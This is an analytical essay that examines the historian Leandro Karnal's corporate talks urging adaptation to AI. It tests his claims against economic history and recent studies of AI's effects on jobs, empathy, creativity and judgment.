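# Leandro Karnal on AI, automation and the future of human work

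## Who Leandro Karnal is and where he speaks about AI

Leandro Karnal (born 1963) is a Brazilian historian, newspaper columnist, broadcaster and paid public speaker. He taught until 2019 at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public research university in the state of São Paulo. His audience today is mostly outside the university and includes readers of his books and column, television viewers, millions of social media followers, and the companies, councils and schools that book him for talks. He discusses artificial intelligence in those talks as one example of a wider theme that everything keeps changing and people and firms must adapt.

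### From colonial history to the lecture circuit

Karnal is a historian whose academic field is far from technology. He earned his doctorate in social history at the University of São Paulo (USP) with a 1994 thesis on religious representation in sixteenth-century Brazil and Mexico, and later published on the history of the Americas and of religion. Djamila Ribeiro's *An Evening Celebrating Culture at Espaço Feminismos Plurais* (2026), a report on the Brazilian philosopher's website about a literary evening with Karnal, also mentions postdoctoral research at the National Autonomous University of Mexico and at France's national research centre, the CNRS. FAPESP's *Leandro Karnal*, an entry in the database of São Paulo's state research funder, lists 20 completed scholarships under his name. This is a solid academic career, but it gives him no special authority on labour markets or computing,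 so his remarks on AI have to be judged by the evidence he gives for them.

Accounts differ slightly on how long he taught at Unicamp. Rápido no Ar, a news site that covers the city of Limeira, and ABCD Jornal, a paper from the industrial suburbs of São Paulo, both give more than twenty years, while Djamila Ribeiro gives nearly two decades. The two outlets' accounts are probably not independent, because they printed almost the same biographical lines, including the figure of more than 9 million followers. Those lines look like text that a speaker's office gives to organisers. Rápido no Ar also described him as still teaching at Unicamp, years after he had left.

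He writes a column for the daily newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* (Estadão). He began co-hosting CNN Brasil's nightly commentary programme *CNN Tonight* in 2020 and later presented *Universo Karnal* on the same channel. He has also appeared on the television news programme *Jornal da Cultura* and in *Café Filosófico*, a series of public philosophy lectures. His books had sold more than three million copies by July 2026, according to Djamila Ribeiro. The better-known ones, such as *O dilema do porco-espinho* ("The porcupine's dilemma") and *Todos contra todos* ("Everyone against everyone"), are essays on loneliness and hatred for general readers, written in a style close to that of his talks.

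### How a corporate talk works

Karnal gives *palestras*, paid talks that Brazilian organisers book for their events. In Chapecó, in the southern state of Santa Catarina, he spoke at an event organised by the young entrepreneurs' group of ACIC, the local business association. About 800 people came, according to ACIC's *Iniciativa e liderança são destacadas por palestrantes do 20 Minutos*. Limeira's city council had him open a week of events for the tenth anniversary of its civic school. The municipal university of São Caetano do Sul had him speak about the future of education to more than a thousand people at a celebration of Teachers' Day and Public Servants' Day.

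In October 2017 the historian Fernando Nicolazzi looked up the topics that clients could choose from on Karnal's speaker site. *Muito além das virtudes epistêmicas* (Nicolazzi, 2018) lists some of them: ethics, corruption, leadership, hatred, strategic planning, vanity, change management, *protagonismo* and the "liquid world". In business Portuguese, *protagonismo* means taking charge of one's own career or project. "Liquid world" comes from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman and describes a society whose institutions, jobs and ties no longer hold a stable form. The site did not offer talks on colonial chroniclers, Karnal's specialism. AI fits easily under change management or the liquid world, and a speaker can add it without writing a new talk.

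The market for such talks is becoming more organised. Sacchitiello (2026), in *Palestrantes*, reported that Mynd, an influencer business, was opening a unit to supply experts for panels and events. Administradores' *IA, engajamento e gestão de pessoas impulsionam a demanda por palestras*, a 2026 article on a Brazilian management site, links demand for leadership talks to the adoption of AI and the pressure this puts on managers. The article may be promotional, so its claim about demand warrants some caution, but it shows how sellers now market these talks.

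ACIC's president said he wanted the event to offer knowledge that people could apply in the daily life of their companies, and its coordinator said the aim was to inspire. The evening had the motto "Provoke the transformation", with four speakers in turn and time for networking. The event's name, "20 Minutos", is also its time limit. ACIC's *7ª edição do 20 Minutos proporcionará inovação e networking* describes speakers who must share their most valuable insights in twenty minutes, which is fewer than 3,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace.

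These conditions favour the maxim. A careful speaker would say that AI shortens some tasks in some firms, and that its effects on employment depend on demand, wages and management. That takes several minutes to explain and still doesn't tell a shop owner in the audience what to do, whereas "adapt" takes a second to say. A reporter with a few paragraphs to fill will then keep the line that sounds complete and drop whatever qualified it, so readers of the news report can't tell how much the speaker qualified it.

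Shortage of time can't be the whole explanation, though, since Karnal also speaks in maxims when he has a full hour. Nicolazzi, citing an interview in the magazine *Veja*, describes the mixture of jokes and learned quotation as Karnal's declared strategy for drawing the public towards authors who matter. That is a reasonable defence of popularisation, but it works less well for a forecast about jobs, because listeners need to know the conditions attached to the claim, which a quotation from Epicurus doesn't give them.

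### Nicolazzi's comparison of two talks

Nicolazzi, who teaches at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, based his article on videos of two Karnal talks, one for a company and one for historians.

On a Sunday in May 2017, Karnal spoke to more than 25,000 people in Rio de Janeiro at an event for Hinode, which sells cosmetics through multilevel marketing. Hinode's sellers, called "consultants", win prizes as they rise through the ranks: a cruise, then a trip to Tahiti with a Rolex, and at the top a luxury car. The hall had a VIP area with white sofas and waiters. Karnal walked on to techno music and a light show while an announcer introduced him as Brazil's most requested speaker and a Unicamp professor. He spoke for exactly one hour on the question "Am I happy?" and referred to Sartre, Epicurus and Gandhi.

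Nicolazzi admires Karnal's skill but dislikes much of what he does with it. Karnal criticised growing individualism, then urged the sellers to look at people's faces, specifically those of their customers. Nicolazzi argues that this turns concern for other people into a sales technique. Karnal's account of success also troubles him. Karnal told the audience that he wakes at four every morning, and that luck is what idle people call the effort they didn't make. Nicolazzi notes that Karnal didn't mention earning his doctorate at a public university on a public grant. Karnal also presented Brazil's social crisis as an opportunity, a test that separates professionals from amateurs.

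Two years earlier, in May 2015, Karnal gave the inaugural lecture of the graduate programme in history at the Federal University of Uberlândia. He opened with Marx and moved on to Bauman. He joked that anyone without a compulsion to read was in the wrong career and should sell Amway, Avon or Jequiti, companies that work much as Hinode does. He named entrepreneurship, the prosperity gospel and self-help as three great "theologies" of the twentieth century, and called entrepreneurship the most imbecilic magic formula that capitalism had yet created. He also told the students to write for the general public and stop addressing eight specialists at a conference, but added that historians cannot place themselves inside the logic of the market.

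Nicolazzi says that he is not ranking the two talks morally, although he is plainly ironic about the Hinode event. He argues that in both cases the audience shaped what the speaker said. Historians like to ask what their discipline offers society, and he wants them also to ask what society demands of a historian, because that demand influences what the historian says. In Rio the audience wanted reassurance, and Karnal did not question the equation of sales with happiness. In Uberlândia the students expected someone to unsettle their habits, and he did.

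Nicolazzi draws on Herman Paul, a Dutch theorist of history, who uses the term "scholarly persona" for a model of how to be a scholar, made up of lasting dispositions that a person cannot put on and take off like a mask. Karnal's range is hard to square with this, and Nicolazzi asks which of the two Karnals on stage we are supposed to take seriously. He answers with the work of Pierre Dardot and Christian Laval, French authors who describe neoliberalism as a norm that pushes each individual to behave like an enterprise. On this view, the two talks complement each other even where their content conflicts, because a professional in a competitive market gave each audience what it had come for. Nicolazzi concludes that a historian's duty extends beyond telling the truth to whom he tells it, what they do with it and how it works in that setting.

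Two talks are weak evidence for a judgement on a career. Nicolazzi chose two that contrast sharply, and Karnal may simply have changed his mind about entrepreneurship in the two years between them. The article includes no response from him, predates ChatGPT and doesn't discuss AI. But the Chapecó talk fits the pattern fairly well. In it, Karnal gave a business audience steps to successful entrepreneurship and again advised his listeners not to believe in luck. A line from one of his business talks is therefore good evidence of what he tells business people, but weaker evidence of the position he would defend to colleagues who could press him.

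### The dated record

The talks below differ a good deal in how much of Karnal's own wording survives.

| Date | Audience | What survives | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | History graduate programme, Uberlândia | Video, with quotations in Nicolazzi | Not in Nicolazzi's account |
| May 2017 | Hinode sellers, Rio de Janeiro | Video, with quotations in Nicolazzi | Not in Nicolazzi's account |
| Early August, probably 2023 | Business association, Chapecó | Four quoted passages and paraphrase in ACIC | Yes |
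| 15 August 2023 | City council's civic school, Limeira | One quoted sentence and paraphrase in Rápido no Ar | Not in the report |
| 30 October 2023 | Municipal university, São Caetano do Sul | Topic and atmosphere in ABCD Jornal, no quotation | Not in the report |

Besides these talks, Karnal has a course on skills for times of change at PUCRS Online, the distance-learning arm of a Catholic university in Porto Alegre. He also made a remark on ethics in a 2022 interview before the congress of ABCR, the association of Brazil's toll-road operators.

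The years for Limeira and São Caetano follow from the weekdays in the local reports. The year for Chapecó is less certain because ACIC's page is dated only "04/08". ACIC's *Conhecimento e inspiração para mais de 900 pessoas* puts the event's seventh edition on Thursday the 15th, which fits August 2024, and Karnal was not among the speakers. The eighth was scheduled for 14 August 2025, according to ACIC's *Alexandre Capella é confirmado como palestrante da 8ª edição do “20 Minutos”* (2025). Capella had also shared the stage with Karnal, so the two evenings are easy to confuse, but a report from 4 August cannot describe an event held ten days later. Another speaker on Karnal's night mentioned an app released eight days before the pandemic and a phone service his firm had launched "last year", which puts the talk in 2021 at the earliest. If the event ran once a year, 2023 is the most likely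 year, though 2022 is possible.

Only the Chapecó report quotes Karnal on AI. ACIC organised the evening and wrote the report, so it is unlikely to be critical. In the one sentence quoted on the subject, Karnal warns that whoever doesn't work with "this" will fall behind, and only the reporter's lead-in identifies "this" as artificial intelligence. The business statistics that follow are paraphrased, and ACIC does not name the surveys behind them. There is even less evidence from Limeira, where the organisers banned recording and the published quotation is parting advice on listening to others and being happy. Karnal's columns, books and broadcasts are better evidence of his considered views than either report, because there he controls the wording and has room to develop his points.

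### Terms for testing his claims

ACIC's report does not define "artificial intelligence", which is normal for a talk, but more precise terms are needed to check the claims. *Automation* is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine or program. It is much older than AI and includes welding robots and payroll software. *Generative AI* produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions. ChatGPT is the most familiar example, and if the Chapecó talk dates from August 2023, ChatGPT had been public for about eight months by then.

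A *task* is one piece of work, such as drafting a letter. An *occupation* is a set of tasks, and a machine may take over some of them without eliminating the job. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A small invented example shows why exposure is not a forecast of layoffs, though people often read it as one.

Suppose eight secretaries each work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of those hours drafting letters. If a program halves the drafting time, each secretary needs only 35 hours for the same work. The office total falls to 280 hours, which seven people could cover, so the firm might cut one post. But if faster drafting leads the firm to take on one-seventh more work overall, the total returns to 320 hours and all eight are as busy as before. Exposure to the program is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on demand and the employer's decision,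 and a warning that those who ignore AI will fall behind accounts for neither.

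## Constant change, past technological revolutions and job loss

Karnal has applied his theme of constant change to schooling and the pandemic as well as to AI. Such a broad idea is hard to dispute, but it is much less obvious that it gives workers reason to expect to come through the changes AI brings. The reports of his talks contain little evidence on that point, so the evidence has to come from economic history and recent employment data.

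### The only certainty

In Chapecó, Karnal told his business audience that every human being changes at every instant and that everything is constantly transforming. He said companies and the country are transforming too, "and we need to adapt to that". According to ACIC, he said that the world has changed while people remain tied to old models, and gave AI in business as his example. He finished by saying, "Changing is hard. Not changing is fatal."

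Karnal's claim that every person changes at every instant doesn't quite fit with the idea that people can stay stuck in an old model. Presumably he means that people age and their circumstances change whether they like it or not, while habits and business practices change only when somebody decides to change them. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper work out which of her habits are out of date, because it was just as true when those habits served her well.

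In August 2023, Karnal gave a talk in Limeira titled "Education in the liquid world". He spoke about the world's constant change and, in Rápido no Ar's paraphrase, concluded from it that people must keep learning. Bauman's use of the "liquid" metaphor was gloomier, because he thought a society without stable institutions leaves individuals to find private solutions to problems they didn't create.

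Karnal's most detailed outline of how people react to change comes from a lecture he gave during the pandemic on resuming work and personal life after Covid-19. It was part of PUCRS's *Competências profissionais, emocionais e tecnológicas para tempos de mudança*, a course he shared with the retail executive Luiza Helena Trajano. One slide, headed "irrational reactions", lists *saudosismo* (nostalgia), *negacionismo* (denial) and *histeria* (hysteria). Later slides cover fear, the challenge of change, resilience and adaptation, and the future of work, but none of them mentions AI. Two others are headed "inequality" and "the role of the state", which suggests that Karnal did not treat adaptation as a purely private matter, at least in that lecture.

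Labels such as "denial" are riskier for reactions to job loss than for reactions to a pandemic, where the virus exists whatever anyone believes. A worker who resists a machine may understand it well and correctly expect the gains to go to someone else. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in the 1810s, were mostly skilled workers who knew the machines and objected to employers using them to cut pay, so their resistance need not have been irrational, even if their tactics were hopeless.

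### From constant change to advice for workers

Although Karnal is a historian, no dated report of a talk shows him comparing AI with the printing press, the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Such comparisons are common in talks about AI, so he may well have made one in a column or a broadcast, but that is not reason enough to attribute one to him.

His advice needs something like a precedent all the same. Written out in full, the argument would go roughly like this:

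1. Technology has always changed work.
2. The people who adapted came through.
3. AI is a change of the same kind.
4. So workers today should adapt.

Karnal has said publicly that change is constant and that people should adapt to it. Most of the dispute is about two further claims, that adaptation worked in the past and that AI resembles past technological revolutions, which are a reconstruction of his argument.

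The claim that "the people who adapted came through" can easily become true by definition. If a weaver who found a good job in a mill counts as having adapted, and one who looked for such a job and failed counts as having clung to the old model, no evidence could contradict the claim. To test it, a researcher would have to define adapting beforehand, for example as retraining or moving to another town, and then compare people who did it with similar people who didn't.

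It also conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that total employment recovers after a wave of automation. There is good historical evidence for this. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The second is that displaced workers recover too. This doesn't follow from the first, because the new jobs may appear in another city, appear decades later, or go to younger workers who are paid less.

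Britain's hand-loom weavers are the standard example of workers who lost out to new technology while their industry grew. Textile output boomed and the mills hired in large numbers, but many of those hired were women and children, and the weavers' earnings collapsed. An economist who only counted jobs would have overlooked the weavers' losses, as would a speaker who told young mill workers that those who adapt come through.

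### Engels' pause

Economists are studying earlier disruptions, from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression, in the hope that they can help society prepare for AI, according to *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho* (Casselman, 2026), a *New York Times* article that the Brazilian site InfoMoney ran in Portuguese. The Industrial Revolution is the harder example to use to reassure workers.

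In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for a long period when British output grew but wages barely rose. Friedrich Engels had described the misery of English factory towns in 1845, near the end of that period. Allen combined Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates of output with Charles Feinstein's index of real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%.

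The 12% rise in average pay between 1780 and 1840 works out to about 0.2% a year. Someone who worked for forty of those years would have seen average pay rise by less than 8%. Output per worker rose by 46% over the same sixty years, so pay relative to output fell by almost a quarter.

The pattern then reversed. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 90% from 1840 to 1900, while real wages rose by 123%. Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New machinery raised the demand for capital and with it the rate of profit, so income shifted towards owners. Owners saved and invested much of that income, and once capital per worker had grown enough, wages began to rise along with productivity. On this account, the profits of the lean decades funded the investment that later raised wages, though workers who died before then did not benefit.

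The pause in wage growth may have been shorter than Allen estimates. Gregory Clark built a different series in which wages rise sooner and faster, though Allen replied that Clark's price index was at fault. Machines were also only part of the cause, because Britain was at war with France for much of the period and its population was growing fast.

Even a shorter pause would be a problem for the argument. Allen's wage figures are averages, so they include people who left a dying trade for a growing one. Many of them did what Karnal recommends, and for a generation or more the typical reward was small. The history supports the hope that living standards eventually rise, but it gives much less support to the promise that a worker who adapts will personally share in that rise.

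### Whether AI is the same kind of change

There are two main reasons to think that AI might break the pattern, its speed and the kind of work it reaches.

The speed at which a trade shrinks affects who has to adjust. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and half a century later Britain still had more than 100,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton. When a trade shrinks that slowly, much of the adjustment happens as older workers retire and their children choose other work. If the same shrinkage took ten years, it would have to be absorbed by people in mid-career, who have mortgages and less time to earn back the cost of retraining.

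Firms can reorganise slowly even when a tool spreads quickly, as the economic historian Paul David showed for electricity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners swapped the steam engine for one big electric motor and left the rest of the plant alone. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The same may well happen with AI in a law firm or a town hall, but the delay is likely to be shorter because an office worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, without a new building.

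The worry about the kind of work is more serious. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical and routine work, and displaced workers could move into jobs that called for thinking. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* that AI competes for those jobs too, and that nobody knows of a third field, beyond the physical and the cognitive, in which people will always keep an edge. His argument is a reason not to treat AI as just another technological change like the earlier ones. Karnal put the book on the reading list at the end of his PUCRS slides, though recommending a book doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it.

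One answer to Harari is that machines have taken over mental work before. "Computer" was once the job title of a person who calculated for a living, and electronic computers did not cause mass unemployment. This only partly answers him, because the older machines automated arithmetic while people still did the writing, programming and judgement, and generative AI is used for all three.

A better answer relies on comparative advantage. As long as computing power costs something, firms do best by using it where it saves the most and leaving other work to people, even if machines could do everything better. So there should still be jobs, but this argument doesn't show how well they would pay, and pay was also the problem in Britain. If a machine can do the same task, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost, and that cost may keep falling.

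Many well-informed people doubt that ordinary adjustment will be enough. Neves (2026), in *Criadores da IA e vencedores do Nobel fazem alerta*, reports that almost 200 economists, researchers and leaders signed a letter in July 2026 calling for urgent action to prepare governments and workers. The letter isn't evidence that jobs have been lost, but it does make "hysteria" a poor description of the concern.

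### Evidence from Brazil and Denmark

The most relevant Brazilian evidence comes from Daniel Duque's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, a study for FGV IBRE, the economics institute of the Getulio Vargas Foundation. Duque starts from an estimate by Paulo Peruchetti, Fernando de Holanda Barbosa Filho and Janaína Feijó that almost 30 million Brazilians, or 29.6% of those in work, had occupations with some exposure to generative AI in the third quarter of 2025. About 5.2 million of them were in the most exposed group. The summary printed above Duque's article refers to 30 million workers whom AI "impacts", but Duque distinguishes exposure from impact and set out to measure the impact.

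To do that he used PNAD Contínua, Brazil's official household survey, from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. AI might already have pushed some people out of exposed jobs, so he couldn't simply compare the people in those jobs with everybody else. Instead, he used data from the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release, to estimate how likely people were to work in a highly exposed occupation, given their age, sex, schooling, race, state and urban or rural residence. He then followed the employment and real pay of people with high and low predicted exposure, separately for three age groups.

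As a hypothetical example of how to read the results, suppose the coefficient for employment in some quarter is −0.10. A group with a predicted exposure of 0.4 would then have lost two percentage points of employment relative to a group with 0.2, compared with the gap before ChatGPT.

Duque found that the employment and pay estimates for people aged 18 to 29 became increasingly negative after ChatGPT's release and continued to fall through 2024 and 2025. For ages 30 to 44 and 45 to 59, the employment estimates stayed around zero, though he notes a recent downward drift in older workers' pay. He plots the estimates by quarter and gives no headline percentage, so the study shows which age groups lost ground more clearly than it shows the size of their losses. He interprets the results as a sign that AI is taking over entry-level tasks, either directly or through experienced staff who use it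 to do work that juniors used to do.

The timing and the age pattern fit that explanation, but predicted exposure is a demographic profile, so anything else that hit young, educated city dwellers after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Duque controls for shocks to each state's urban and rural areas, but this would not account for a nationwide slump in graduate hiring.

He also subtracts each age group's existing trend, which he estimates from only three quarters of data before ChatGPT. By mid-2025 he has extended that trend over eleven quarters, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. Still, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar concentration among the youngest workers in American payroll records in 2025, which makes it less likely that the pattern is a chance result specific to Brazil.

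If Duque is right, the job losses have fallen on the people who least fit the description of workers clinging to old models. A 22-year-old looking for a first office job has no old model to cling to, and may be better at using AI than the manager who isn't hiring.

Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics, is less worried. In Grupo Amanhã's *Nobel da economia diz que impacto da IA no emprego é superestimado*, he argues that macroeconomic data do not support the fear of mass unemployment and that AI has mostly assisted workers, not replaced them. This is an expert's opinion about total employment. Young people in certain occupations could lose jobs with barely any change in the national unemployment rate.

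*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, offers stronger evidence for calm. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, before and after the tools arrived. They also compared employers who encouraged chatbot use with those who didn't. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero in every occupation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, roughly an hour in a 37-hour Danish week, but little of that gain showed up in their pay.

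Humlum and Vestergaard measured actual chatbot use, whereas Duque had to predict exposure from demographics, so their design is better for learning how chatbots affected people who already had jobs. It is less suited to detecting jobs that employers never advertised, which is how Duque explains the harm. Both studies could therefore be right. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then, so a precise estimate of zero effect for that period is weak evidence about jobs in 2026.

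## The human abilities he says keep their value

If AI is taking over entry-level office tasks, as Duque's Brazilian figures suggest, young workers will want to know which abilities can still get them hired. Karnal has named several that he thinks matter, but no dated talk or interview shows him arguing that they matter because machines lack them. He named them in a talk on leadership, a set of slides from the pandemic and a few remarks about education and ethics, without linking them to AI.

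### What he names and what he leaves out

Karnal gave his fullest list in Chapecó, where he spoke about transformational leadership. In ACIC's paraphrase, he said that human leadership needs authenticity, empathy and adaptation. Authenticity means acting with purpose and making room for self-expression. Empathy means showing the team respect and concern. Adaptation means that the leader adjusts to the team's needs by offering flexibility and support.

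The phrase "human leadership" probably comes from a definition that the American consultancy Gartner published in June 2022, which has the same three parts and almost the same explanations. Gartner was responding to what employees had come to expect after the pandemic and the spread of hybrid work, not to AI. ACIC doesn't mention Gartner, but Karnal may have credited it on stage and the reporter may have left that out. Either way, the list looks more like standard management advice of the time than a historian's view of what machines can't do.

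The slides from his PUCRS lecture add emotional intelligence, autonomy and *curadoria* (curation), but only as headings. Emotional intelligence usually means recognising and managing one's own and other people's emotions. Curation usually means selecting what is worth knowing from far more material than anyone could read. Autonomy could refer to working at home without a supervisor, a pressing matter in 2020, or to thinking for oneself. The second meaning is closer to his parting advice in Limeira, where, as quoted by Rápido no Ar, he also told people to have their own opinion and keep their free will.

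Karnal also includes ethics. In Agência iNFRA's *É hora da gente pensar que ser inteligente é ser ético*, an interview given before the toll-road operators' congress in August 2022, he says it is time to think that being intelligent is being ethical. This is doubtful as a description of intelligence, since many clever people are dishonest. It makes more sense as a proposal to stop admiring cleverness that harms others.

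Creativity and judgment are missing from these lists. He came closest to discussing creativity in Chapecó, where he put persistence above invention by saying that many people can have good ideas, but the entrepreneur repeats and knows that he has to act. He came closest to judgment when he cited surveys in which 95% of Brazilian leaders felt insecure when making decisions, which measures their confidence rather than how well they decide.

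The omission of creativity and judgment is slightly surprising because both were already standard in such lists. Slides on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, list ten skills for 2020, attributed to the World Economic Forum. The list includes both abilities, along with emotional intelligence and resilience, which also appear in Karnal's slides.

He has also suggested that writing might lose its value. In a 2015 interview with IHU On-Line, a publication of the Jesuit university Unisinos, he said that formal writing was in universal decline and that people might soon not need to write, because they were communicating without it. He did not mention machines doing the writing in that interview.

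### Three claims that need different evidence

Talks about lasting human abilities tend to run together three claims:

- Machines cannot do this.
- Machines do it worse than people.
- People prefer to get it from a person.

The philosopher Carvalho (2023), in *As máquinas podem cuidar?*, defends a moderate version of the claim that machines cannot care for people. He argues that caring for someone takes practical know-how bound up with feeling, and that machines are far from having it. Nunes and Garbarino, in *Paralelos entre as inteligências natural e artificial*, also treat feeling, morality, creativity and ethics as limits of present AI, because emotion helps shape the conclusions people reach. Deweik (2026), in the *Veja São Paulo* column *O último privilégio humano*, claims that AI does worse than people. The column's summary puts AI at the average, for now, and people at the top.

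The distinction matters because each claim can fail in a different way. One clear counterexample disproves the claim that AI cannot do something. The claim that AI does it worse than people may be true now and false within months. A preference for people can survive even when nobody can tell the outputs apart, but it depends on what customers want and what they will pay.

Karnal's Chapecó list supports none of the three claims, since it compares good leaders with bad ones. His remark about ethics could support the "cannot" claim if machines have no ethics, but he didn't say that. His best material is about teaching, and it comes closest to supporting the claim about preference. He told IHU On-Line that a lesson is a personal interaction that passes on enthusiasm. He said that a good teacher makes up for a missing laboratory, while a bad one cancels out the best laboratory. If pupils hear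 that *Os Lusíadas*, the Portuguese national epic, is essential but never see their teacher reading, he said, they conclude that the praise is rhetoric.

This is a good argument, better than most that speakers now offer on the subject, because some things work only if the listener believes the speaker means them. But Karnal was comparing teachers with other teachers and with equipment such as microscopes. A chatbot is harder for teachers to compete with than a microscope because it can reply.

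### Empathy and emotional intelligence

Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht tested written empathy in a 2025 paper in *Communications Psychology*. Across four experiments, 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and compared AI replies with human ones. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them overall. This held when the human writers were trained crisis-line responders, and also when participants knew which replies came from AI.

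That finding counts against the claim that machines write worse consolation than people do, but the participants were judging replies to somebody else's troubles. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Matan Rubin and colleagues had people describe their own emotional situations and sent them AI-written replies, telling some that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference was largest for replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI also gave lower ratings.

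The two results are compatible. Rubin and colleagues kept the source of the text constant and changed the label, so they measured the effect of believing that a human wrote it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and in their experiments the AI's better wording outweighed any disadvantage from the label. So the claim that machines cannot produce empathic replies is false, and the claim that they do it worse is wrong at least for short written messages, but there is real evidence that people prefer empathy from a person.

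Tests of emotional intelligence give a similar result. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Most of the questions are about what someone in a described situation feels or should do. Emotional intelligence in people also includes controlling their own feelings, as when a manager keeps her temper while a client shouts at her. That part doesn't apply to a model, because it has no temper to control.

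Empathy and adaptation, as Karnal defined them in Chapecó, also depend on power. An employee whose father is ill may appreciate a kind message, but needs the week off. A chatbot can draft the message and work out who will cover the shifts, but it can grant the leave only if the firm gives it the authority, regardless of its emotional skill.

### Creativity and judgment

At least in mathematics, Deweik's summit did not stay human for long. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities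 certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

AI can't copy a proof that doesn't yet exist, so it is hard to keep saying that it only recombines what people have already worked out, unless mathematicians do the same. A person still guided the approach for much of the way, so the case shows much more clearly that machines can be creative than that they can do without people.

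Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a checker can reject a wrong step at once, whereas no such checker exists for a joke or a shop window. For a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, and the less creative writers gained most, but the AI-assisted stories also resembled one another more. A shop owner who asks the same chatbot as her competitors for ideas may get a better campaign than she could have devised alone, but it may also look like theirs.

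Karnal's remark that many people can have good ideas holds up fairly well. If AI makes good ideas easier to come up with, more of the value should lie in choosing among them and carrying them out. But AI agents now carry out a good deal of work too, so persistence could also lose value.

The best public comparison of human and machine judgment comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Wilson reports that they led by 20 points in spring 2025, and that the gap in spring 2026 was about as small as in the summer.

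Forecasting is only part of a manager's judgment. A bot may estimate a 30% chance that a new branch will fail as well as a professional would, but the owner still has to decide whether to accept that risk and whether she wants to run a larger business. Forecasting questions also come with a deadline and an agreed rule for settling the answer, while managers often have to work out what the question is. Still, if Karnal's 95% is roughly right, most Brazilian leaders would welcome help estimating probabilities, and they can now get it cheaply.

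### Responsibility, trust and presence

The best reply on Karnal's side is that people may still want a human, even if a machine's diagnosis, lesson plan or letter of condolence is just as good. They may want someone who is accountable for the diagnosis, someone they have reason to trust, and someone who is in the room.

Responsibility is the strongest of these grounds. Alsones Balestrin, a professor at the business school Fundação Dom Cabral, made a version of the argument in a talk covered by Grupo AMANHÃ's *A IA é a “bicicleta do cérebro”, defende pesquisador* (2026). He compared AI to a bicycle, which multiplies a person's effort but goes nowhere without a prepared rider and safe equipment. The comparison is partly outdated, because an AI agent can work for hours without human input. But when the work goes wrong, a client can sue the firm or the professional who approved it, not the software.

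Karnal told IHU On-Line in 2015 that this kind of accountability varies between professions. A doctor's mistake can kill a patient and an engineer's can bring down a bridge, he said, while a teacher's may surface only years later, when a doctoral student can't place an accent mark correctly. He meant this as a criticism of teaching, but it also suggests that responsibility will protect some professions more than others, because it is worth most where clients can trace a failure to a particular person.

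Even where responsibility keeps its value, it may not protect many jobs. An engineer might sign ten sets of drawings a week, prepared by four assistants. If software did the drafting, she might sign thirty and employ one assistant to help check them. Her signature would be worth more, but three assistants would have lost their jobs.

The value of trust and presence depends on the preference that Rubin and colleagues measured. That preference is real, but their ratings don't measure how much people would pay, or how long they would wait, to act on it. Someone may prefer a human counsellor and still use a chatbot at two in the morning because the counsellor costs too much or has a waiting list. The preference could weaken as people grow up with these systems, or strengthen if machine-made sympathy becomes so common that people stop counting it as sympathy. Nobody has data covering a long enough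 period to settle this.

### Whether employers pay for them

Recent Brazilian coverage includes many predictions that human abilities will become more valuable. Sampaio (2026), in *Na era da IA, conhecimento técnico deixa de ser o principal diferencial*, reports that specialists at an investment conference saw rising demand for critical thinking and continuous learning. José Roberto Tadros, who heads the commerce federation behind the vocational training network Senac, told Carneiro (2025) that the future labour market would value human skills. Schelp (2026), in *Precisamos deixar as referências do passado para compreender o mundo atual*, covers a business event where speakers called for training leaders for the AI era and for valuing human imperfections.

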